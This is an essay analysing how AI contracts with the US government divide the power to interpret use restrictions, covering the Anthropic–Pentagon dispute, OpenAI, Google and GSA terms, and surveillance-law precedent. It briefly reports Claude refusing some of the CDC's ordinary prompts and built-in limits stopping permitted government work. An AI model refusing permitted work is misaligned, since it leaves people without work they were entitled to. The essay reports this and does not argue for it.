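# Who Interprets an AI Use Restriction When the Buyer Defines the Terms

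## What does it mean for a buyer to interpret its own restriction?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence mostly sell access to their models on conditions, including use restrictions, which are contract terms that set out what the buyer may not do with the system. Technology suppliers very often limit use to certain countries or industries, or rule out use by children, as Chatham House pointed out in *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026). AI suppliers usually list their restrictions in a usage policy, which customers accept when they sign up.

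For an ordinary customer, the supplier in practice decides what a use restriction covers, because it wrote the policy and can close the account. Some large buyers, above all the US military, insist on deciding this for themselves. A buyer that interprets its own restriction has a good deal of room to choose a favorable reading, but the restriction can still limit it, because some readings are too implausible to defend.

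### Restriction and safeguard

A technical safeguard is a control in or around the model, such as a trained refusal or a filter, that can block a use regardless of what the contract allows. Suppose an analyst working for the buyer makes a request that the usage policy forbids. If the supplier trained the model to refuse such requests, it refuses. If the only restriction is a contract term, the analyst gets an answer and the buyer has breached the contract, possibly without anyone outside the buyer's organization knowing.

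In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and has customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, lacks much of this protection. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score but cannot interfere with the model. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the customer has it. The court called the usage policy, as applied to military work, "a purely contractual limit".

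Safeguards can also stop work that nobody meant to forbid. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial model, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave weight to evidence that built-in limits had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A safeguard applies an interpretation the supplier chose beforehand, while a restriction is interpreted when someone wants to do something.

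The difference became a public dispute in early 2026. The US Department of Defense ("the Department"), which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, had signed an agreement with Anthropic in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. According to Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, it originally accepted the company's restrictions. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the buyer use the system for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to drop them. At 3:47 that afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. A little over an hour later Hegseth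 announced a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from certain procurements on security grounds. The two courts just mentioned have since reached opposite results on the measures against the company, under different statutes.

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* attributed the impasse to "two narrow exceptions" to lawful use, but the two sides were also arguing about who decides. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth told the company that the Department's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, did not dispute that the Department makes military decisions. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), a scholar of procurement law, compared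 Anthropic's position with the deal that its rival OpenAI struck with the Department within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Both companies wanted guardrails on much the same subjects. In Tillipman's view, the key distinction was who would have the authority to interpret them.

### Four powers

Interpretive authority is the power to decide what a term means and whether a given use falls under it. People tend to speak of it as one thing that a party has or lacks. It is more useful to split it into four powers, because a contract can leave them in different hands:

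- the power to read the term first, before the work starts;
- the power to have one's reading prevail if the parties disagree;
- the power to know the facts of use, meaning what the buyer actually did with the system;
- the power to impose a consequence, such as cutting off the service or ending the contract.

The buyer normally interprets the restriction first, because the buyer is the one about to act. Tillipman describes the government under an "any lawful use" clause as "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". A supplier that wants to interpret the restriction first has to make the buyer ask permission at some point, and a military buyer has obvious reasons to dislike that. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who negotiated for the Department, stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leadership had wanted the Department to call the company in real time for any exception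 to one of its red lines. He called this an approval role in the chain of operational decisions. The Northern District court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

Even a passing doubt about a term can matter to a commander. According to the D.C. Circuit, a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation left the Department unsure that the model would perform as needed. The Northern District court gave a milder account of what appears to be the same episode, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a software vendor and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Neither account shows that the Department planned to misinterpret the term because it wanted to be the first to interpret it.

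When lawyers ask who interprets a contract, they usually mean who has the power to make their reading prevail. That power may belong to a court, an arbitrator, or, if the contract says so, one of the parties. But it matters only once there is a dispute, and a dispute requires the other side to know that the use took place. A supplier with an excellent argument about what "surveillance" means may never get to make it, because it may never learn of the use.

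The clearest real case of divided powers comes from outside the United States. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported allegations that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) responded that its standard terms prohibit this type of use, and it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a review. Microsoft's president told employees in September that the reviewers relied on the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and did not open the customer's files (Smith (2025), *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). This evidence supported parts of The Guardian's account, including the Israeli defense ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's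 subscriptions.

So the Israeli unit was the first to interpret the restriction, which it did simply by going ahead. It also knew how it was using the service, while Microsoft did not. Smith conceded that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. But Microsoft could turn the service off, so its own reading of "mass surveillance" prevailed without a court ruling. It is less clear how much this hurt the unit. Lawfare cites Israeli press reports in which military officials claimed that the unit had anticipated the move and backed up its data first.

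Anthropic was in a weaker position with the Department than Microsoft was with the Israeli ministry, because it could neither see how the model was used nor switch it off. It could only refuse to supply the next model, end the relationship, or go to court, all after the use had taken place.

None of the four powers is much use alone. A supplier that has full logs of every prompt but no remedy can see how the buyer uses the system but can't act on it. A supplier that can cut off service but has no logs depends on journalists to find out about the use, as Microsoft did. And a buyer that has formally agreed to let a court interpret the contract gives up little control if the court will never hear of the use.

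### Judging one's own case

International lawyers call a clause self-judging when it makes a party's own view the test. States put such clauses in treaties so that they can take on an obligation and still get out of it when they think their essential interests are at stake. In *If the State Considers*, Schill and Briese (2009) describe these clauses as a way for a state to keep the power to interpret them, "in full or in part". If a treaty allows measures "necessary" for a state's security, an outside judge can ask whether they were necessary. The typical self-judging wording, "which it considers necessary", makes the question at least partly about what the state thought.

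A contract for AI can let the buyer interpret its own restriction. For example, a restriction could bar the Department from using the model for "mass surveillance of Americans", or it could bar "any use which the Department considers to be mass surveillance of Americans". Under the first wording, a court would ordinarily apply objective review and decide for itself whether the use was mass surveillance. Under the second, self-judging wording, it might apply only good-faith review and ask whether the Department's judgment was honest and plausible, not whether it was correct. In many cases, both kinds of review would give the same result. But if the judge thinks the Department's judgment was wrong but honest and plausible, the Department loses under objective review and wins under good-faith review.

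Schill and Briese argue that a tribunal generally keeps its jurisdiction under a self-judging clause, but that the clause changes how closely it reviews the dispute. They reject, as a general rule, some states' argument that such a clause shuts the courts out altogether.

They also separate discretion from deference. Discretion is an entitlement that the text gives to the state, and a tribunal that overrode it would exceed its own powers. Deference is restraint that a tribunal chooses to exercise, for example when a government is better placed to judge an emergency, and the tribunal may exercise less of it in the next case. A military buyer could benefit from either. Even with neither on paper, and without the word "considers" anywhere in the contract, it could still decide almost everything, because it reads the term first and nobody else knows the facts.

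Wording can also leave interpretation to the buyer, though less obviously. The Decoder, citing The Atlantic, reported that the Department had repeatedly softened its commitments in earlier drafts during the Anthropic talks with phrases like "as appropriate", and that Hegseth's team was ready to drop the words on the last day. The phrase "as appropriate" doesn't specify who judges what is appropriate, so in practice whoever is acting will decide.

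### The location-data example

In a hypothetical case, an agency's contract for an AI model bars "mass surveillance of Americans" but does not define those words or mention purchased data. The agency buys commercial location records from a data broker. The records come from apps on ordinary phones and carry device numbers instead of names. The agency has the model link the records and infer each phone's probable owner and employer from where it spends its nights and days. The model then adds perhaps a church, a clinic, and a list of the other phones it is often near, producing profiles of several million people. When the supplier finds out and objects, the agency replies that purchased data is not surveillance.

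The agency can reasonably argue that surveilling people means watching them or intercepting what they send, and that it did neither. The broker collected the records, and any company with the money could have bought them. US agencies have reasoned similarly. In *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*, Bang and Gallagher cite a 2022 government report according to which agencies treated data bought from brokers as "publicly available information" that they could acquire and analyze without a warrant. The agency might add that the practice was publicly known when the parties signed, and that a supplier who wanted to forbid it could have asked for a clause against it.

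The supplier will answer that surveillance is defined by what the watcher ends up knowing. If the agency had sent officers to follow each of those people for a month, nobody would hesitate to call it surveillance, and the profiles contain much the same information. Amodei made a similar argument in a public statement, writing that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant under current law, and that powerful AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of any person's life. On this view, linking the data is itself surveillance, and the agency used the model to do exactly that. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, likewise treats the Pentagon's access to commercial language models as a surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans.

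There are readings in between. Surveillance might begin when the agency builds profiles from the records it bought, or only when an official opens one. The purpose might also matter. An agency searching for a foreign spy ring may collect records on millions of Americans it has no interest in, and it is debatable whether it has surveilled them.

Existing law does not clearly settle the question. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for persistent location information, but the government in that case had demanded the records from a phone company, not bought them on the open market. In *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023), the privacy group EPIC drew attention to an official finding that the intelligence agencies had no formal, community-wide position on such purchases even after that ruling. Even if the law on warrants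 were settled, the meaning of the contract would still be open, since two parties can agree to forbid something that the Constitution allows.

The invented case closely resembles a real dispute. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reported that Michael had pressed Anthropic to let the Department gather and analyze unclassified commercial data, such as people's locations and the websites they had visited. In March 2026 Senator Ron Wyden wrote to Amodei and three rival companies to ask whether they prohibit government customers from using their products to analyze such data. Bang and Gallagher report that Wyden said the dispute was about practices that "may be technically legal".

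A careful judge could rule either way on what "mass surveillance of Americans" means in this contract. But the agency did not have to wait for a ruling before acting on its own interpretation. It ran the model and produced the profiles before the supplier knew about them.

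## How do current AI contracts divide the power to interpret?

Whether the supplier in the location-data example could have stopped the agency depends on their contract, and outsiders have seen only parts of the real contracts. A court order quotes some of Anthropic's restrictions for the Department. OpenAI has published extracts it selected from its own agreement. The public knows about Google's terms only from press reports. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for agencies across the federal government, has published a full standard clause, which it rewrote twice in 2026.

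### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth issued his order on "any lawful use" clauses in a January 9, 2026 memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Tillipman notes that officials had 180 days to comply, a period that ended in early July. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department had already told Anthropic in fall 2025, during talks about its GenAI.mil platform, to drop all its restrictions and let the Department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

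A term like this shifts the power to interpret without mentioning it. It removes every limit except the law, so a supplier who objects to a use has to argue that the use is illegal. By the time the supplier objects, the Department will normally have asked its own lawyers, and government lawyers have at times read "lawful" very broadly.

Hegseth also told the Department to choose models "free from usage policy constraints" that could get in the way of lawful military work. Tillipman takes this to cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms. That reading fits Hegseth's public statements at the time that the Department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars", although "usage policy" could also be read more narrowly to mean only a written document, which would exclude technical filters.

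### Anthropic's restrictions

Anthropic set its limits for military work in a usage policy. The companies that agreed to it were the Department's platform partners, whose systems the Department has used to access Claude Gov since March 2025. By January 2026 the military version of the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, which went beyond the commercial version. The military version had always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

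Those two bans use ordinary words and don't refer to any statute, which on paper favors Anthropic. A judge would have to decide what "mass surveillance" means, and showing that the law permits the practice would not settle the question. Anthropic's position was otherwise weak, because the bans were purely contractual and the company could not see how the Department used the model.

The Department had also accepted the policy indirectly, through a prime contractor. In the memo that justified the supply chain risk designation, Michael complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned a use that was "clearly permitted" under Anthropic's contract with the Department's prime contractor. The buyer was therefore interpreting a contract between two companies. Anthropic also had a direct agreement with the Department from July 2025, which Tillipman identifies as an Other Transaction agreement,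 a type made outside the government's standard procurement rules. She points out that when a contractor stands between the developer and the government, the rights and restrictions may be spread over several contracts, and the developer's own agreement may not determine how the military uses the model.

### OpenAI's two versions

OpenAI reached its deal on February 27 and published extracts the next day, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Department may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The limits follow from there:

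- The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control.
- It will not take over other high-stakes decisions for which the same authorities require human approval.
- The Department will not use it for "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of US persons, "as consistent with these authorities". The authorities are the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence work, and applicable Department directives.
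- It will not serve domestic law enforcement, except as the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in policing, and other law permit.

These limits are narrower than the "red lines" that OpenAI announced on the same page. One red line forbids any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the quoted contract language forbids this only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control over the weapon.

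Criticism followed immediately, and on March 2 OpenAI announced two further sentences. Tillipman credits the change to a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. The first sentence, "consistent with applicable laws", bars the Department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The second adds that "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including by buying or using commercially acquired personal or identifiable information.

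OpenAI also reported that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. This restriction leaves much less to interpret because it depends on who the user is. It is usually easier to agree on whether an analyst works for the NSA than on whether a given analysis amounts to surveillance. However, OpenAI says the Department "affirmed" this restriction, which does not appear in the contract language that OpenAI quotes.

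### Google's reported terms

According to press reports from April 2026, Google's terms state that its system "should not be used for" certain sensitive purposes, but they give the company no right to "veto" the government's decisions. Google also agreed to help adjust its filters when the government asks. If the reports are right, the Department gained influence over the technical safeguards as well as the contractual restrictions. Google's filters may therefore end up applying the Department's reading of the limits, whereas an OpenAI filter applies OpenAI's reading until OpenAI changes it.

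### The GSA clause

The March draft of GSA's clause GSAR 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have extended the Department's approach to civilian agencies. It gave the government an irrevocable license, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also provided that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", though it did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights. A supplier would therefore have had to switch off an optional filter, but could apparently have kept a refusal the model had learned in training. The draft did not explain who decides whether a policy is "discretionary". In practice, the agency would have encountered the refusal first and formed its own view.

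The same draft limited what the supplier could learn about how agencies used its model. It called for "eyes off" handling, under which the supplier's staff could look at prompts and outputs only as far as strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. Neither purpose clearly covers checking whether an agency is complying with a use restriction. Staff also had to record each time they looked, in a log the government could see. Suppliers had to report any change that materially weakened a model's guardrails within seven days, but agencies had no matching duty to report what they did with the model.

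After suppliers objected, GSA published a heavily revised draft on June 17. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found that it dropped both the "any lawful" license and the ban on refusals. The new license covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that it extended only to the commercially available features needed to fulfill the contract. This shifts authority toward the supplier. If an agency bought a chatbot to draft letters and then wanted to use it to profile people, it would have to show that the order covers profiling, and the supplier can read the order as well as the agency can. The revised draft kept the limits on human access to government data.

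GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a change an agency makes to its own purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately, with an effective date of October 19, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that GSA planned to add the clause on November 6 to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalog of standing contracts, and that formal rulemaking would follow. Will's account of the changes since June does not mention a return of the "any lawful" license, so the narrower one has probably survived. GSA told suppliers not to expect a line-by-line comparison.

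Other parts of the final clause favor the buyer. The clause overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service. Both earlier versions let the government suspend use until the supplier had fixed performance problems, while the final version lets it suspend use "at any time". The government may also test the model for bias, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government". That last phrase is close to self-judging wording, though the buyer is judging the supplier's conduct rather than its own. In Will's follow-up article *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

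The final clause also adds a definition of "government usage context". It covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal, individually or together, how the government works. Will traces the definition to a test Tillipman proposed in July for deciding which data deserve protection. Protecting these records is sensible because a foreign spy could learn a lot from an agency's pattern of prompts, but largely the same records would alert a supplier to misuse.

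The table sets out who holds each power under the terms described so far. Several entries are inferences from partial texts.

| Terms | Reads the restriction first | Whose reading prevails in a dispute | Knows the facts of use | Can impose a consequence | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's restrictions for the Department | The Department | No known term gives this to either side, which leaves it to a court | The Department | Anthropic can withhold new models or end the relationship, but cannot block a use | Partly quoted in a court order |
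| OpenAI, February and March 2026 | The Department, unless OpenAI's filters act before it | Unknown; the wording leans toward the Department's reading of the law | Both, by OpenAI's account | OpenAI can block uses and, by its own account, terminate for breach | Extracts published |
| Google, April 2026 | The Department | Leans strongly toward the Department | Unknown | Google has no veto and adjusts filters on request | Reported only |
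| GSA draft, March 2026 | The agency | The clause overrides the supplier's policies | Mostly the agency | The agency can suspend use; the supplier may not refuse on policy grounds | Published, superseded |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | The agency | The clause overrides conflicting supplier terms | Mostly the agency; suppliers get access only as needed to perform | The agency can suspend use at any time | Published |

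### How the wording moves authority

AI contracts most often tie a ban to a policy or law that the buyer itself interprets. One example is "No autonomous weapons where Department policy requires human control," because the Department writes, explains and can replace that policy. A ban tied to a statute gives the buyer less control, since it can't rewrite the statute alone. But its lawyers will be the first to say how the statute applies to a new kind of software, and they may be the only ones to do so for a long time.

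The March 2 wording opens with "consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman finds it unclear whether those words reinforce the ban on domestic surveillance or limit it to surveillance that the law already forbids. She thinks they refer to authorities that the Pentagon interprets. OpenAI's first announcement gives that view some support. In it, OpenAI said that the Department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract made explicit that such surveillance falls outside lawful use.

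There is a decent argument on the other side, though, based on the sentence about commercial data. US agencies have long held that they may buy such data without a warrant. If the ban merely repeated existing law as agencies read it, the sentence forbidding them to track people with purchased data would have almost no effect, and judges generally prefer a reading that gives each part of a contract some effect. So the amended wording probably forbids some things the Department considers lawful, and in this respect it is better than its critics allowed.

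In the location-data example, that sentence would take away the agency's best defense, that purchased data is not surveillance. The agency would then rely on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", arguing that it was looking for a foreign spy ring and that the profiles of several million Americans were a by-product. Tillipman warns that if the contract leaves "domestic surveillance" undefined, the parties may argue over whether it covers personal information produced by a broader task, and the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition".

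An honest buyer has reason to want such a qualifier, because without it one American's phone number in a foreign data set might put the Department in breach. But the qualifier also weakens the supplier's position by requiring it to prove intent, which only the buyer knows directly. Even with a full log of prompts, the supplier could see what the agency did with the model but might not be able to tell why.

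The phrase "the Department understands" is harder to assess. Contracts often record how a party understands a term, and the wording helps OpenAI because the Department, having signed it, will struggle to argue that purchased data was never covered. It also presents the ban's meaning as the Department's view, whereas "the parties agree that this limitation prohibits" would have made it a shared definition. The difference may not matter much on points the sentence covers. But the Department could claim that its understanding also controls anything the sentence leaves out, such as data that a friendly government hands over for free. A court might well reject that claim, because the phrase describes an existing understanding and doesn't give the Department the power to form new ones.

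Google's reported terms use "should not be used for", which is weaker than "shall not". In a contract, "shall" normally creates a duty, while "should" can be read as advice. "Not intended for" is weaker still, because it describes the supplier's intention rather than a promise by the buyer. If a ladder is labeled "not intended for use as scaffolding", a painter who uses it that way has broken no promise to the manufacturer. Such wording may protect the supplier from blame, but it does little to restrain the buyer.

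A no-veto term works differently. It leaves the restriction's meaning alone but removes the supplier's power to act on its own reading. The restriction and the no-veto term could in principle coexist, just as a landlord may have no right to bar the door to a tenant who keeps a dog but may still sue for breach of the no-pets rule. It is hard to tell from a few reported phrases whether Google kept any such right to complain afterwards. That would depend heavily on whether "should not" creates a duty at all.

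### Tillipman on framing

Tillipman argues that framing "determines who has interpretive authority", and that these choices of wording largely explain why the Department accepted OpenAI's limits and rejected Anthropic's. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself. OpenAI defined similar limits by reference to legal authorities and Department policy, with the government interpreting both. Tillipman says the Department accepted this arrangement because it removed the risk that a supplier would disable the system during an operation, and because it looked like an agreement rather than a constraint.

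That seems right about the bargaining but a little too strong about contracts. Referring to the Fourth Amendment in a contract does not make the Department its final judge. If a dispute over OpenAI's terms reached a court, the court could decide what the amendment requires, just as it could decide what "mass surveillance" means under Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's published extracts contain no term that makes the Department's legal opinion final. The framing of a restriction affects which arguments a supplier can make and how much weight the government's own practice carries, but it does not determine who makes the final decision.

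Tillipman could reply that the final decision hardly matters, because the contractor's recourse is a disputes process that may finish months or years after the contested use, and the government's interpretation applies until then. This is a convincing description of practice, but it applies to Anthropic's framing as well. The Department would also have been the first to interpret "mass surveillance of Americans", and Anthropic would have been unlikely to find out how it did so. An explicit ban strengthens the supplier's case in a dispute but doesn't make the supplier more likely to learn that it has grounds for one.

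### "As they exist today"

Because OpenAI's limits depend on outside law, critics asked what would happen if the government changed that law. OpenAI answered that its contract refers to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", and that the Department would have to follow the current standards even if the rules later changed. This would protect against the Department loosening a restriction by rewriting its own policy.

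The published extracts of OpenAI's contract do not support the claim that it fixes the rules "as they exist today", since neither that phrase nor an equivalent appears in them. The only document cited with a version date is DoD Directive 3000.09, the Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, "dtd 25 January 2023". That date appears in a sentence about verification and testing before deployment. The sentence that forbids the system to direct weapons independently refers only to "law, regulation, or Department policy", with no date. If the Department issued a looser directive, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 testing rules still applied, but it would be much harder to argue that the 2023 position on human control did too.

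The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are parts of the laws' names and don't limit the reference to the original texts, which Congress has amended many times. Executive Order 12333 appears without a date, although presidents have amended it as well. The extracts also describe both laws and directives as "applicable", which most naturally means whatever applies when the Department uses the system.

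The best argument for OpenAI relies on a rule about statutes. When one US statute refers to another by its title or section number, courts tend to read the reference as meaning the version in force at enactment, whereas a reference to a general body of law changes with that law. The Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019). By analogy, the contract might fix FISA, which it names, as it stood at signing, while "applicable law" would continue to change. The analogy is loose, because a contract means what its parties agreed, and OpenAI's extracts put named acts and general references in the same sentences. It also would not fix the policy that the weapons ban refers to, because that reference is entirely general.

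The full contract may contain a sentence that freezes all the law it refers to. Tillipman observes that without the complete text, the public can't tell how the freeze works or how anyone would enforce it. But even a perfect freeze would fix only the words of the law. If every statute and directive stayed as it was in February 2026, the Department could still adopt a new legal opinion about what they permit. Tillipman writes that the parties' agreement about the law lasts "exactly as long as the government's interpretation does not shift". To guard against such a shift, the parties would have to write the interpretation into the contract. The March 2 sentence on commercially acquired data does this for one issue, and it comes closer to a freeze than any of the references to statutes.

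### Enforcement through the system itself

OpenAI relies on technical safeguards as well as contract wording. It runs the model in the cloud behind what it calls a safety stack, which includes classifiers, programs that sort requests and outputs and can flag forbidden ones. OpenAI says that it keeps full discretion over the stack and that this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It also says that cleared engineers and safety researchers will be "in the loop", and that other labs have reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's findings about Claude Gov largely support that last description in Anthropic's case.

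If all this works as described, OpenAI can learn at least something about how the Department uses the model and can prevent a use without waiting for a court, neither of which Anthropic could do. Its classifiers also apply OpenAI's reading of the limits at the moment of use, which reduces the Department's advantage in interpreting them first. Tillipman, who is skeptical of the contract language, grants that the safety stack may be "the most meaningful protection available". Amodei told Anthropic employees on February 27 that the arrangement was "safety theater", according to an article that the government later relied on in court.

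A lot depends on what a classifier can detect. In the location-data example, it might flag a request to link device numbers with addresses. It would have more trouble telling whether the phones belong to Americans or whether the agency holds a warrant, and it could not detect intention at all. OpenAI's cleared staff could ask about these things, but the published extracts don't require anyone to answer them. They may also be unable to describe a classified use to colleagues without clearance, including the people at OpenAI who would decide whether to object.

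OpenAI argues that a cloud-only model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need a model running on the device itself. This excludes a drone that must keep working after it loses its connection, but less obviously a weapon with a reliable link to a data center. A model can also inform lethal decisions while running on a server. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude, deployed on classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System, was generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign. People presumably still approved those targets, but a rule about where the model runs cannot govern how carefully they did so.

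Two provisions of the agreement may also conflict. Tillipman asks which one controls if the safety stack blocks something that the permission for all lawful purposes would allow. OpenAI could answer that the Department bought "the AI System" with its safeguards in place, so the permission never covered using it without them. It could add that the permission requires consistency with "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The Department could reply that the same sentence mentions "operational requirements", and that in January its Secretary had called for models free of such constraints. The published extracts don't settle which provision controls.

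OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described the matter more in terms of bargaining than contractual rights. He told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He said he hoped that having the best models would encourage the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", and he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the Department whatever it wanted.

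## What does "lawful" rule out when the government reads the law for itself?

How much an "any lawful use" clause excludes depends on who decides what the law means. Executive branch officials nearly always decide first, and when a program is secret, years may pass before anyone outside the government can challenge their reading.

### From agency lawyers to the courts

An official who wants to do something new normally asks a lawyer in the same agency. A hard or important question may go to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small office in the Justice Department whose opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. Nobody argues the other side before OLC, and many of its opinions stay secret. A court gets involved only if someone entitled to sue brings a case.

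OLC has tended to read the president's military powers broadly. It has advised that a president may order strikes abroad without Congress's approval if they serve an important national interest and are too limited in nature, scope and duration to count as a "war" under the Constitution. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, an essay by a former CIA lawyer, calls the office's current test "laughably toothless". Other government lawyers sometimes resist OLC's positions. According to *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers of the blog, OLC under President George W. Bush claimed that the president had inherent power to collect Americans' phone and internet records in bulk without warrants, and many Justice Department officials threatened to resign over it.

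To get a ruling from a federal court, a person must show standing, meaning a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, results from the conduct in question, and could be remedied by a ruling. Secrecy makes this very hard, as the Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) shows. In 2008 Congress amended FISA, the law on intelligence surveillance, to let the government target foreigners abroad without showing that each one was an agent of a foreign power. Lawyers, journalists and human rights organizations sued the day the amendment became law, because they regularly spoke with people the government was likely to target. Under the earlier law, the government had already intercepted thousands of calls and emails of one lawyer's client.

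The Court ruled five to four that they had no standing, because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and theirs depended on a chain of five guesses:

- the government would target their foreign contacts;
- it would use the new power to do so, and not one of its older ones;
- the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which reviews such surveillance in secret, would approve;
- the government would succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications;
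- the plaintiffs' own conversations would be among them.

The money they had spent to avoid being overheard did not count either, because they had spent it out of fear of something that might never happen. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the interceptions were as likely as most future events that common sense tells us will happen.

The plaintiffs could not replace those guesses with facts, because only the government had them. At the hearing, someone suggested that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was listening to the plaintiffs. The majority rejected this, partly because a terrorist could then sue to find out whether he was under surveillance. It also held that even if nobody else would have standing, that was no reason to grant it to these plaintiffs.

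The majority pointed to other forms of judicial review. The FISC reviews the government's procedures, a defendant must receive notice if the government intends to use evidence from the surveillance, and a communications company that is ordered to assist can challenge the order. An AI supplier that sells a model by contract receives no such order. Because it has its own contractual rights, it would not have to prove that the government had spied on it, but it would still have to find out how the model was used.

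### "Relevant" phone records

Less than four months after that decision, a leak revealed how far the government had stretched the meaning of one word in a surveillance statute. The National Security Agency (NSA) had begun collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in late 2001. The records listed the numbers, times and durations of calls, but not what people said. At first the program rested only on authorizations that the president renewed every thirty to forty-five days, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent watchdog within the executive branch.

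In 2006 the government put the program under a statute, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant to an authorized investigation (other than a threat assessment)". On May 24 the FISC, which usually hears only from the government, approved using Section 215 to collect phone records in bulk. The government argued that practically all call records were relevant to terrorism investigations because the NSA could not know in advance which ones it would need. With the whole set, an analyst could start from a suspect's number, find every number it had been in contact with, and repeat the search on the results twice more.

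The FISC renewed its approval about every ninety days, 41 times by February 2015. According to the Board, no FISC judge issued an opinion explaining the legal reasoning until August 29, 2013. On June 5 of that year, The Guardian had published a leaked order that directed Verizon to hand over its call records every day.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, sued within a week. Its case is also named after James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence. It went differently because the leaked order proved that the government had the ACLU's records. A district judge dismissed the suit in December 2013, but the federal appeals court in New York reversed on May 7, 2015. Judge Lynch (2015), in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper*, wrote that the government's concept of relevance was "unprecedented and unwarranted".

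Lynch reasoned that a record is relevant or irrelevant to a particular subject, and the government had not named a particular investigation. It was in effect treating all counterterrorism as one enormous investigation. Its reading also made the exclusion for threat assessments meaningless. The FBI can open these inquiries without specific facts to justify them, and if it could not use section 215 for them, it could hardly use it to store everyone's records before any inquiry had begun. The theory was not limited to phone records, so it would also have let the government collect everyone's financial, medical and email records.

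The government also argued that Congress had approved its reading by renewing section 215 in 2010 and 2011. But few members knew what they were approving. Members could read a briefing paper only in a secure room, and the ACLU said, and the government did not dispute, that they could not bring their staff. In 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not share the paper with other members.

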